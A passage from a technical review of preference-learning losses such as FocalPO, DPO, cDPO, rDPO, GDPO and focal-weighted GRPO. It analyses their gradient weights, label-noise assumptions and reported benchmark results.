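$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c|x)}{\pi^*(y_r|x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - c$$

With 90% agreement and β at 0.1, the first term on the right is about 22, so perfect training would overcome a deficit of 20 but not one of 30. But this limit explains only a small part of the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated the ideal score for four preference-trained models for a range of β values. The median ideal scores were between 73% and 99%, while the models actually scored between 40% and 54%.

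Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. As they trained Pythia, ranking accuracy and win rate first rose together, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Training a model to rank more pairs correctly may therefore make its own answers worse. The pairs that were hard to correct were much longer than the easy ones, in which the chosen response tended to be clearly better than the rejected one. All the training runs used a single data set.

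### Two meanings of "misranked"

FocalPO weights each pair based on *p*, which depends on how far the two responses' probabilities have moved from the reference model. Ranking accuracy instead compares those probabilities directly. Chen and colleagues point out this distinction.

Before DPO training, all of the implicit reward model's margins are zero, so every pair starts at *p* = 0.5 and the model ranks none of them. Ranking accuracy still counts roughly half of the pairs as wrong at this point. *FocalPO* inaccurately describes DPO as failing to correct wrong rankings that the implicit reward model made before training.

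The two measures can also disagree later in training. With β at 0.1, a pair with a deficit of 30 needs a margin of 3 to change order. At *p* = 0.9 its margin is only 2.2, so Chen and colleagues would still count it as misranked, while FocalPO would treat it as one of the pairs the model has learned best. Their finding is therefore weak support for reducing the weight of pairs with a low *p*, and the case for FocalPO depends on its own experiments.

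### The step from one factor to the other

FocalPO's developers reversed the sign of the exponent in the focal factor, (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>, so that the factor grows as a pair becomes easier:

$$L = -(1-p)^{-\gamma}\log p$$

In their experiments this version often produced gradients that were not valid numbers. The likely reason is rounding. Once a computer rounds *p* to 1, the factor becomes infinite and the logarithm becomes zero, and their product is undefined. The developers therefore replaced the loss with

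$$L_{FocalPO} = -p^{\gamma}\log p$$

and called the replacement an approximation, up to a constant. Both factors rise with *p*, and both equal 1 when γ is zero. Otherwise they behave differently at each end. As *p* approaches 1, the first factor grows without limit and the second approaches 1. As *p* approaches 0, the first approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.

The two losses differ by more than a constant. At γ = 0.05, the published setting, both fall to zero as *p* approaches 1, but at *p* = 0.01 they differ by 0.95. Both favor easy pairs over hard ones, but the first version does so by adding weight to easy pairs and the second by taking weight from hard ones. FocalPO is therefore a new loss that shares only this general effect with the one its developers started from.

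### What the published loss does to each pair

As with focal loss, the product rule gives the gradient weight:

$$w(p) = (1-p)\,p^{\gamma}\,(1+\gamma\ln p)$$

The table compares this weight with those of three other losses: ordinary DPO, the loss before the substitution, and focal loss in its original direction with γ = 1, which FocalPO's developers also tested.

| *p* | DPO | Before substitution, γ = 0.05 | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Original focal loss, γ = 1 |
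|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

At this γ, the loss before the substitution is almost identical to DPO's, so nearly all of FocalPO's difference from DPO comes from the supposed approximation.

FocalPO still gives misranked pairs the most weight. Its weight curve peaks near *p* = 0.1, at a margin of about −2.2. A pair there gets about seven times the weight of one at *p* = 0.9, compared with nine times under DPO. *FocalPO* describes the curve as bell-shaped, with the highest weights at margins close to zero, and concludes that the loss shifts attention to correctly ranked pairs. Correctly ranked pairs do gain slightly relative to misranked ones, but no pair gets more weight than it would under DPO.

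In practice, FocalPO caps the weight of the worst-ranked pairs. Under DPO the weight keeps rising towards 1 as *p* falls, while under FocalPO it never exceeds about 0.71 and drops to 0.46 at *p* = 0.001. This could limit the damage from mislabelled pairs, but how much it matters depends on how many pairs fall that low, which the FocalPO paper does not report. With the β of 0.01 used for Mistral, a margin of −2.2 requires the chosen response's log-ratio to be about 220 lower than the rejected one's.

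SimPO also reduces the emphasis on misranked pairs, but it does so by subtracting a target from the margin, so that a pair has to be ranked correctly by a certain amount before its weight fades. Applied to the ordinary loss, a target of 1 would cut the ratio between the weights at *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.9 from nine to about four, a larger change than FocalPO makes.

FocalPO needs a small γ because its gradient changes sign when *p* falls below *e*<sup>−1/γ</sup>. At γ = 0.05, this threshold is about two in a billion. At γ = 1, it would be 0.37, and training would push every pair below it further into the wrong order.

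Reversing the factor also reverses focal loss's effect on confidence. When nine in ten annotators agree, focal loss with γ = 2 lowers the optimal *p* from 0.9 to 0.69, whereas FocalPO raises it to about 0.92, ignoring margins too extreme to matter in practice. FocalPO's developers suggest that it smooths the preference probabilities and curbs overconfidence in wrong rankings, but in this example it makes the model slightly more confident than the annotators are.

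### The benchmark results

FocalPO's developers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tested them on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, FocalPO | 54.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 20.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
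| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 21.5 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-7B, FocalPO | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beat DPO in all six comparisons, but only one of the gains is clearly larger than the sampling error. That gain was on Llama-3, where FocalPO's length-controlled win rate was 6.5 points higher than DPO's, which is more than the unpaired 95% interval of ±4.9. Its raw win rate was only 2.3 points higher. Since the correction for length helped FocalPO much more than DPO, FocalPO's answers were probably shorter. SimPO shows the same pattern. Its raw win rate equaled DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 5.5 points higher.

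The length-controlled gain on Mistral was 1.9 points. Near a win rate of 20%, the interval is about ±3.9 points, or ±2.8 if comparing results prompt by prompt removes the usual amount of shared variation. The Arena-Hard gains of 1.5 and 0.7 points are smaller than the error under either calculation, as are FocalPO's leads over SimPO, which never exceed 2.3 points. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, and *FocalPO* reports no repeated runs.

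The methods did not all receive the same tuning. For Llama-3, the developers tried four learning rates for each method they trained and reported the best result. For Mistral, they used one published set of hyperparameters for both DPO and FocalPO. The comparison with DPO is more even than those with SimPO, KTO and ORPO, which used publicly released models and so also reflect differences in how other teams trained. To avoid overfitting γ, the developers kept it at 0.05 for both Llama-3 and Mistral, but they do not explain how they chose that value.

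FocalPO's average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness was about two points higher than DPO's for Mistral and 0.3 points higher for Llama-3. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3 scored 72.6 with FocalPO and 75.4 with DPO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods on a smaller model trained for GSM8K.

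### The test of the original direction

*FocalPO* also compares both weightings with DPO. A model trained with the original focal factor, (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>, which emphasises misranked pairs, did worse than DPO, while one trained with the FocalPO loss, which emphasises correctly ranked pairs, did better. The paper presents this as evidence that training should concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

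However, the experiment changed the strength of the weighting as well as its direction, using γ = 1 for the original factor and γ = 0.05 for the reversed one. As the table of gradient weights shows, the original factor removes about four fifths of the weight from a pair at *p* = 0.9, while FocalPO removes about two fifths from a pair at *p* = 0.01 and much less from most others. The result might mean that emphasising hard pairs is harmful, or only that a large departure from DPO is harmful.

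Setting γ to 0.05 in both factors would not have made the test fair either, because the exponents act on different quantities and the same γ doesn't give them equal strength. At 0.05, the original factor gives weights of 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.093 at the four values of *p* in the table, which are almost the same as DPO's. A better test would try several values of γ for each factor.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison. The two focal models shared one, while DPO kept its official settings. At the start of training, when every pair is at *p* = 0.5, the original focal loss has a gradient 15% smaller than DPO's, and FocalPO's is 7% smaller. Each loss may need its own learning rate, but the experiment did not tune it separately for the original and reversed weightings.

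### Weighting prompts in group-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, most focal-style methods keep focal loss's original direction and give more weight to what is hard for the model. They commonly build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program marks each one right or wrong. GRPO then compares each mark with the group's average, raises the probability of answers that did better and lowers the probability of the rest. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every mark equals the average and the prompt contributes nothing.

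A prompt is "hard" here if the model usually fails it, as measured by the model's success rate *s* over its own attempts. In object detection, a hard example was a box that the detector classified wrongly or with little confidence. Both definitions describe what the model can't yet do, and both use labels that are usually more reliable than those of preference pairs. But object detection also had a thousand background boxes for every object, and success rates have no similar imbalance.

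GRPO already weights prompts by difficulty. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) derives GRPO's effective weight as √(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the fraction of correct answers. The weight is highest when half of the answers are correct and falls to zero when all or none are. *MCPO* (2026) also identifies the mismatch between this weighting and the actual mix of prompts as a weakness.

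*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this weight by a focal factor, (1 − *s*)<sup>γ</sup>, where *s* is the prompt's success rate. With γ = 0.5, the paper's usual choice, the weight peaks at a success rate of one third instead of one half. Prompts with no correct answers still contribute nothing.

They reduce the weight of easy prompts to stop the model from forgetting rare correct solutions, which has little to do with class imbalance. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are correct, but one valid method appears in only 5% of its answers. The table gives the probability, from their formula, that a group produces an update without containing that method.

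| Answers per group | Probability of an update that misses the rare method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 32 | 19% |

Such an update makes the common solutions more likely, partly by taking probability from the rare one. Very small groups often produce no update, and large groups usually include the rare solution, so the risk is greatest for medium-sized groups. Groups of eight are common in practice.

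Plyusov and colleagues therefore measured both the success rate in a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second measure falls when a model loses its rarer solutions. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight.

| Training | One attempt | At least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 |
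| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 |

GRPO made the model much more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could ever solve. F-GRPO restored almost all of that range. Across three language models and three versions of group-based training, the focal factor raised the 256-attempt score by 3.9 points on average and never lowered the single-attempt score on mathematics.

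A factor below 1 shrinks the updates as well as redistributing them, so Plyusov and colleagues also ran plain GRPO with the learning rate reduced to match (third row of the table). The lower learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points on the 256-attempt measure. On benchmarks outside mathematics, it recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, so the focal weighting appears to have contributed more there. FocalPO's comparison of the two weighting directions had no such control.

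Heckel and colleagues go further than F-GRPO by giving prompts weight even when every answer is wrong. One of their schemes has an effective weight of 1 − *s*, the same form as the gradient weight 1 − *p* in DPO. They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B, which began with a success rate of about 2.5% on arithmetic puzzles. The model reached about 80%, compared with 74% under GRPO, and three runs gave similar results. Giving all prompts equal weight also gave about 74%, so the gain came from favouring hard prompts over easy ones. But the choice of weighting made no meaningful difference when they started from models that already solved 30 to 40% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning.

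Other methods differ in how much they emphasize hard prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) amplifies their signal in DAPO, a successor to GRPO, and reports higher accuracy on every model and benchmark tested. *GUI-C²* (2026), which trains models to find items on a computer screen, raises the weight of hard examples only mildly and within fixed limits, to keep noisy examples from dominating.

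*Flat-RLVR* (2026) takes its focal weight from F-GRPO but reverses it, as FocalPO did with focal loss. The method perturbs the model's parameters during training to find solutions that still work when the parameters change slightly. To prevent unstable updates, it multiplies the size of the perturbation by *s*<sup>γ</sup>, so the perturbation is smallest when the model usually fails.

### Focal Reward and unmet criteria

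Many writing tasks have no answer that a program can check. Developers can instead give a judge model a list of criteria, or rubric, and combine its scores into one reward. If each criterion has a fixed weight, a polished answer can earn a high reward while missing the main thing the user asked for. In an example from *Focal Reward*, the prompt asked the model to play a role in the first person, but fixed weights favoured a fluent, detailed answer that was not in the first person.

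Focal Reward estimates how far the model already satisfies each criterion. It averages the criterion's scores over a group of answers, counts the answers with the highest overall rewards more heavily, and divides by the maximum score to get a value *P* between 0 and 1. Each criterion's weight is then multiplied by

$$(1-P+\epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

with γ = 2, where ε is a small constant. If two criteria start with equal weights and have *P* values of 0.9 and 0.4, the factors are about 0.01 and 0.36. The method then rescales the weights to keep their total unchanged, which leaves the first criterion with about 3% of the weight and the second with 97%. Because of the rescaling, the factor does not shrink the overall reward, as an unscaled focal factor would.

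A criterion is "hard" here if the model's best answers still fail to meet it. This is close to the meaning in vision, because the weight depends on what the model currently gets wrong. But a criterion can be hard without being rare, and its score comes from a judge model, which is less reliable than a program that checks mathematics.

The developers trained three Qwen models and tested them on six benchmarks. The better version of Focal Reward beat the best fixed-weight method by an average of 1.38 to 2.50 points, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B on general tasks, the mean score on hard criteria was 3.24 out of ten before training, 5.24 with fixed weights and 5.71 with Focal Reward. The score on easy criteria was almost the same with either method, at 9.51 and 9.50. Answers were about 20% shorter with Focal Reward, so the improvement did not come from writing more.

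An ablation on the same model suggests that the weights have to be updated as the model progresses. Focal Reward averaged 48.62 on the four general benchmarks. Calculating the focal weights once and then freezing them lowered the average to 46.04, about the same as the 46.15 with uniform fixed weights.

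## Label smoothing, overconfidence and wrong labels

Focal loss and its variants change how much weight a pair gets. Label smoothing instead lowers the target for *p* from 1 to something like 0.9. Preference learning researchers usually do this because some labels are wrong, but computer vision researchers originally did it to reduce overconfidence.

### Two reasons for smoothing in vision

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 for an image classifier with 1,000 classes. With a target of 1, a classifier that already has the right answer can always lower its loss a little further by becoming more confident, so it tends to end up more confident than its accuracy justifies. They mixed each label with a uniform distribution over all *K* classes, which gives the correct class a target of

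$$1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

and every other class a target of ε/*K*. With ε at 0.1, the error rate fell by about 0.2 percentage points. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton showed in 2019 that smoothing also improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Neither argument requires any label to be wrong.

Lukasik and colleagues found in 2020 that label smoothing is competitive with methods designed for noisy labels. There was reason to doubt that it would help when labels are wrong, because smoothing a label has the same average effect on the loss as randomly replacing it some of the time, so it appears to add noise to data that is already noisy.

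Preference learning researchers have mostly adopted the argument that label smoothing helps with wrong labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) describe smoothing as a remedy for overfitting to noisy data. They cite Müller and colleagues for this, although that paper is mainly about confidence. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, come closer to the original reason for smoothing, which was to reduce overconfidence. They use it, with ε at 0.25, partly to keep a small language model within a fixed distance of its reference model while an added layer learns to score responses.

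### How often preference labels are wrong

Preference data sets have no answer key, so researchers measure disagreement because they cannot count wrong labels directly. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,461 pairs, each labeled by several people. The annotators were unanimous on 42% of the pairs and split on 46%, and on the remaining 12% their most common verdict was a tie. The paper also checked 8,000 labels from UltraFeedback, a widely used data set with ratings from an AI model. An independent reward model's preferences differed from 22.9% of those labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta and colleagues, 2024) found that human and AI judges chose the same response in 81.3% of 861 comparisons.

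These figures measure how often judges disagree, not how often labels are flipped, since either side of a disagreement may be wrong. If two judges err independently at the same rate ε, they disagree on a fraction 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs. A disagreement rate of 22.9% then implies an ε of about 0.13, and 18.7% implies about 0.10. These estimates count differences of taste as errors and miss mistakes that both judges make. The common choice of ε = 0.1 is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

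### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a note in 2023. Mitchell assumed that each label points the wrong way with a small probability ε. The labelled preference is then right with probability 1 − ε, and this becomes the target in the two-class cross-entropy:

$$L_{cDPO} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p - \varepsilon\log(1-p)$$

In cDPO, ε is the probability assigned to the rejected response. Label smoothing in vision divides ε equally among all classes, including the labelled one, so with two classes the other class gets only ε/2. An ε of 0.1 in cDPO therefore corresponds to 0.2 in vision.

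Since log(1 − *p*) equals log *p* minus the margin *m*, the loss simplifies to

$$L_{cDPO} = -\log p + \varepsilon m$$

In other words, cDPO is ordinary DPO plus a charge on the margin. Differentiating gives a gradient weight of 1 − ε − *p*, which is DPO's weight minus ε. The weight reaches zero when *p* is 1 − ε, at a margin of

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.1, this margin is about 2.2. Above it, the weight is negative and training reduces the margin. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović prove that a smoothed pairwise loss of this form is convex and has its minimum at this margin.

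Smoothing therefore limits how far training can go on any pair, but it does little to reduce the effect of a wrong label. If a good model gives a flipped label a *p* of 0.1, the pair has a weight of 0.8 under cDPO and 0.9 under DPO.

Whether 1 − ε is the right target depends on how the model learns. A model that memorises each pair separately would, under DPO, raise *p* towards 1 for every label, including the flipped ones, and smoothing prevents that. If the model instead learns general patterns, label noise already lowers its confidence. Suppose everyone prefers polite answers, but chance has flipped 10% of the labels. Across many such pairs, DPO's average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.9. With ε at 0.1, cDPO lowers *p* further, to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but the margin falls from 2.2 to 1.5. On clean labels, DPO's margin would have been larger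 than either.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss that corrects for the flips instead. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the loss of the opposite label where cDPO adds it:

$$L_{rDPO} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log p + \varepsilon\log(1-p)}{1-2\varepsilon} = -\log p - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

To see why this works on average, let *A* be the DPO loss of a pair with its correct label and *B* the loss with the label reversed. Before the division by 1 − 2ε, a pair contributes (1 − ε)*A* − ε*B* if its label is correct, which has probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)*B* − ε*A* if its label is flipped, which has probability ε. In the average, the *B* terms cancel and (1 − 2ε)*A* remains, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives *A*, the loss on clean data.

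The simplified formulas show that the two methods do opposite things. cDPO charges for a larger margin, and rDPO pays for one. The gradient weight of rDPO is

$$w(p) = 1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The table compares the weights at ε = 0.1. The last column is for a fourth loss, the exact likelihood of the noisy label.

| *p* | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
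| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.115 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.025 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.088 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.135 | 0.009 |

At *p* = 0.9, cDPO's gradient weight is zero, while rDPO's is still more than twice DPO's. rDPO's weight never falls below 0.125, however confident the model becomes. Each extra unit of margin therefore lowers the loss by at least 0.125, so the loss has no lower bound. rDPO also gives more weight than DPO to pairs with flipped labels. It relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, so that the extra weight moves the model in the right direction overall.

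Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's error shrinks as the data grow. By their bound, rDPO at a flip rate of ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at 10% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes that the model's parameters and outputs stay within fixed limits, which rules out the ever-larger margins that the loss would otherwise reward. Larger margins also make the correction less reliable. In their formula, the variance due to flips simplifies to ε(1 − ε)*m*² before the division by 1 − 2ε, where *m* is the margin.

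The exact likelihood comes from the same noise model. An observed label has probability (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*), and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on this loss, then reject both because their average values on noisy data differ from DPO's on clean data. This is a weak objection to the exact likelihood, because its average loss is still lowest at the clean probability, which training is meant to find. The exact likelihood also nearly ignores labels to which the model assigns very low probability, as the first row of the table shows. This is useful if the label is wrong, but harmful early in training if the model is wrong instead.

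### Random flips and close calls

In their basic form, cDPO and rDPO both assume a single flip rate for the whole data set, as if annotators sometimes pressed the wrong button at random. Real annotators disagree mostly about pairs of similarly good responses. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for this disagreement, because it predicts choices near 50–50 when two scores are close.

Suppose half the pairs in a data set are obvious, with 98% of annotators preferring the better response, and half are close, with 62% preferring it. If each pair has one label, 20% of labels will contradict the majority. A developer might take this for a flip rate and set ε to 0.2.

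| Value of *p* with the lowest average loss | Obvious pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | None; the margin grows without limit | 0.70 |

Ordinary DPO matches the annotators in both cases. cDPO makes the model less confident in preferences that hardly anyone disputes, and rDPO overcorrects because it assumes that 20% of the labels on obvious pairs are wrong when only 2% are. The best ε here is therefore zero, even though 20% of all labels go against the majority.

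Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, write down the more general case, in which the flip rate varies by pair and by direction. If η is the true probability that the first response wins, the probability of seeing that label is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1(1-\eta)$$

where ε<sub>0</sub> is the chance of flipping a label that favours the first response and ε<sub>1</sub> the chance of flipping one that favours the second. DPO learns the log-odds of *q* when it should learn those of η. A correction would need both flip rates for every pair, and nobody has them.

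The idea of a flipped label does not apply to ties, because either label is arbitrary when two responses are equally good. The appropriate target is 0.5, but a constant ε of 0.1 still trains the model towards a probability of 0.9 for whichever response was labelled as preferred.

### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Flipping labels on purpose gives researchers a known noise rate. Chowdhury and colleagues did this after training GPT-2 Large to continue the first 20 tokens of a movie review with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only preference pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, leaving 10,000 for training, and flipped 40% of the labels at random.

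| Training method | Mean reward at 400 steps | Mean reward at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The setting suits rDPO unusually well. The flips are uniform, the close pairs have been removed, the task has a single direction, and the score measures only sentiment, so a loss that keeps enlarging margins can do little visible damage. cDPO finished below DPO after leading at 400 steps, but with swings this large and apparently only one training run per method, the gap is hard to interpret. If cDPO used the true flip rate, it was severely handicapped, because its best *p* for an undisputed preference would be only 0.52, a margin of 0.08, compared with a *p* of 0.6 for DPO.

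Another result in the same paper favours smoothing, though Chowdhury and colleagues do not discuss it. They also trained separate reward models on the flipped labels and used them for reinforcement learning. The final language model earned a mean reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with a smoothed loss and 0.94 with the robust loss.

They then tested the methods on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, without adding noise. They tried four values of ε for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best and used the same value for cDPO without tuning it separately. With Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%. The methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 Large. The paper doesn't report the underlying win rates or error bars for this test. If the improvements are relative, the gaps between methods in percentage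 points are smaller than these figures suggest.

Qu and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-2-7B at three label-flip rates, using summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-5.1 compared the resulting models' answers to 800 prompts with those of a DPO model, presumably trained on the same flipped labels. The win-score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means parity with DPO.

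| Task | Flip rate | cDPO | rDPO | DPO weighted by *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.78 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.76 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.79 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Dialogue | 30% | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

In all six settings, cDPO did worse than DPO and rDPO did better than DPO, by more than the sampling error from the choice of prompts (95% interval about ±0.05). cDPO and rDPO are both baselines in a paper that promotes another method, PACMR-DPO, which learns a weight for each pair and had the highest win-score throughout the main comparison.

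The last column comes from an ablation of that method. The ablation multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the model's current *p*, which reduces the influence of labels that conflict with the model's predictions, much as the exact likelihood does. This rule beat rDPO at flip rates of 20% and 30%. With random flips, a low *p* is a good sign that a label is wrong. The advantage disappeared at 40%, because the model had learned from so much bad data that its *p* was a poorer guide.

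Cho and colleagues obtained much worse results for rDPO. They flipped labels in two data sets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, trained Qwen2.5-7B on each, and measured win rates against DPO trained on the same labels, where 50 is parity.

| Data set | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 48.3 | 44.4 | 48.1 |
| ORPO-mix | 50.0 | 40.2 | 41.5 |

Each figure averages three benchmarks and has a sampling interval of roughly ±4 points, so three of the four results with added noise are clear losses. A further test compared Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with rDPO on partly flipped labels against a DPO model trained on unflipped labels. The rDPO model won 49.4% of comparisons when 5% of its training labels were flipped and 26.9% when 30% were. The table has no DPO model trained on the flipped labels, so it doesn't show whether rDPO helped. Neither test includes cDPO.

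Cho and colleagues may not have tested Chowdhury's method. Their list of baselines cites a paper about correcting DPO for length as the source of "rDPO", although their review of earlier work cites the right paper. They also give no value for ε. The conflict with Qu and colleagues' results may come from a difference in method, in ε or in other training settings.

Cho and colleagues propose PLC-DPO, a method that tries to find the wrong labels. It compares each pair's margin with the recent average, then treats the pair as some mixture of clean, flipped and tied. It reinforces clean labels, reverses flipped ones and shrinks the margin of ties. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair got a higher "flipped" score than a randomly chosen untouched pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

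It was much lower when they corrupted what they call hard pairs, at 29% with a corruption rate of 5%, 49% with 20% and 59% with 30%. At the lowest rate, the method rated the corrupted labels as more reliable than the intact ones. A model's disagreement with a label may therefore identify random flips far better than errors on difficult pairs. In 78% of such comparisons on untouched UltraFeedback data, the same score correctly predicted which labels an independent reward model would reject, so it also carries some information about natural errors.

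### Soft preference labels

A single ε smooths the labels of near-ties and obvious choices equally. Furuta and colleagues instead give each pair its own target, a soft preference label *s* between 0.5 and 1. They asked a large model, PaLM 2-L, which of two responses was better, calculated *s* from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers, and averaged over both orders of the responses. With these labels, the gradient weight of cDPO becomes *s* − *p*.

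They argue that this handles close pairs badly. When *s* is 0.5, cDPO actively pulls the margin back to zero, although two equally good answers give no reason to change the model in any direction. Their alternative, geometric DPO (GDPO), multiplies the margin by 2*s* − 1 inside the loss:

$$L_{GDPO} = -\log\sigma\big((2s-1)\,m\big)$$

GDPO gives a pair with *s* = 0.5 no gradient and treats a pair with *s* = 0.95 almost as DPO would. It therefore uses the soft label mainly to weight each pair, whereas in cDPO the label sets the target margin.

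Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS on a data set of plans for everyday activities, in which they deliberately included many labels of moderate confidence. They then flipped some of the labels. The table shows win rates against answers from PaLM 2-L on 861 test prompts.

| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| 10% | 83.0 | 73.4 | 84.3 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 71.7 | 82.8 |
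| 30% | 79.6 | 70.6 | 81.1 |

The gap between DPO and cDPO is far larger than the sampling error of about four points, although each setting had only one training run. cDPO was already seven points behind without added label flips, so the flips did not cause most of its deficit. As the flip rate rose to 30%, cDPO lost 5.3 points and DPO lost 3.6.

Furuta and colleagues trained cDPO on soft labels, where a flip turned 0.7 into 0.3, but rounded those labels to binary ones for DPO, where a flip reversed the label completely. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of supervision as well as two losses, and it does not test cDPO with a constant ε. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results. Before the flips, DPO's rounded labels always matched PaLM 2-L's preferences, so they contained no errors by that model's standard.

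Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. In their toy problem with 100 possible actions, the training data have one peak among low-reward actions and another among better ones. cDPO reproduced the preferences accurately but left the most probable action in the low-reward region, while DPO exaggerated the preferences and moved probability to the better actions. A language model that always writes its most probable next word may likewise benefit from some exaggeration. If so, the overconfidence that smoothing was invented to prevent is partly useful in DPO, where a larger margin also means a larger change in what the model writes.

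Their other results fit this account. The smoothed model, cDPO, wrote worse responses than DPO, but it had the best average accuracy at predicting which of two responses the AI judge would prefer, including on pairs from models absent from the training data, where DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to between 62% and 66%.

### Comparisons on unaltered data

Most developers train on data without deliberately flipped labels, so results on such data also matter. The main table in *PLC-DPO* covers three models trained on unmodified UltraFeedback and tested on seven benchmarks. A reward model compared each answer with one from a DPO model. cDPO beat DPO in 3 of the 21 comparisons, and rDPO did so in 7.

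| Model | cDPO: wins | cDPO: mean win rate | rDPO: wins | rDPO: mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 of 7 | 46.3 | 4 of 7 | 50.6 |
| Phi-2 | 1 of 7 | 46.4 | 1 of 7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 7 | 45.5 | 2 of 7 | 48.3 |

All three of cDPO's wins are within sampling error, and two come from a benchmark with only 80 prompts. Some of its losses are too large to be sampling error, such as the 7B model's 41.3% win rate on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval.

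However, 50% is not a fair threshold here. In a separate check, Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three random seeds and compared the results with a fixed DPO model from one of those seeds. DPO's mean win rates were 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2, 46.9% on UltraFeedback and 41.3% on Vicuna, a set of 80 questions. The fixed model was evidently a lucky run, and a retrained DPO model would probably have lost most comparisons with it too. For Qwen2.5-7B, cDPO scored 46.3%, 48.6% and 45.0% on the same benchmarks, which is no worse overall than retrained DPO. If the main table used a similarly lucky baseline, as seems likely, its count of wins is little evidence of whether smoothing hurts, though it still shows no sign of a benefit.

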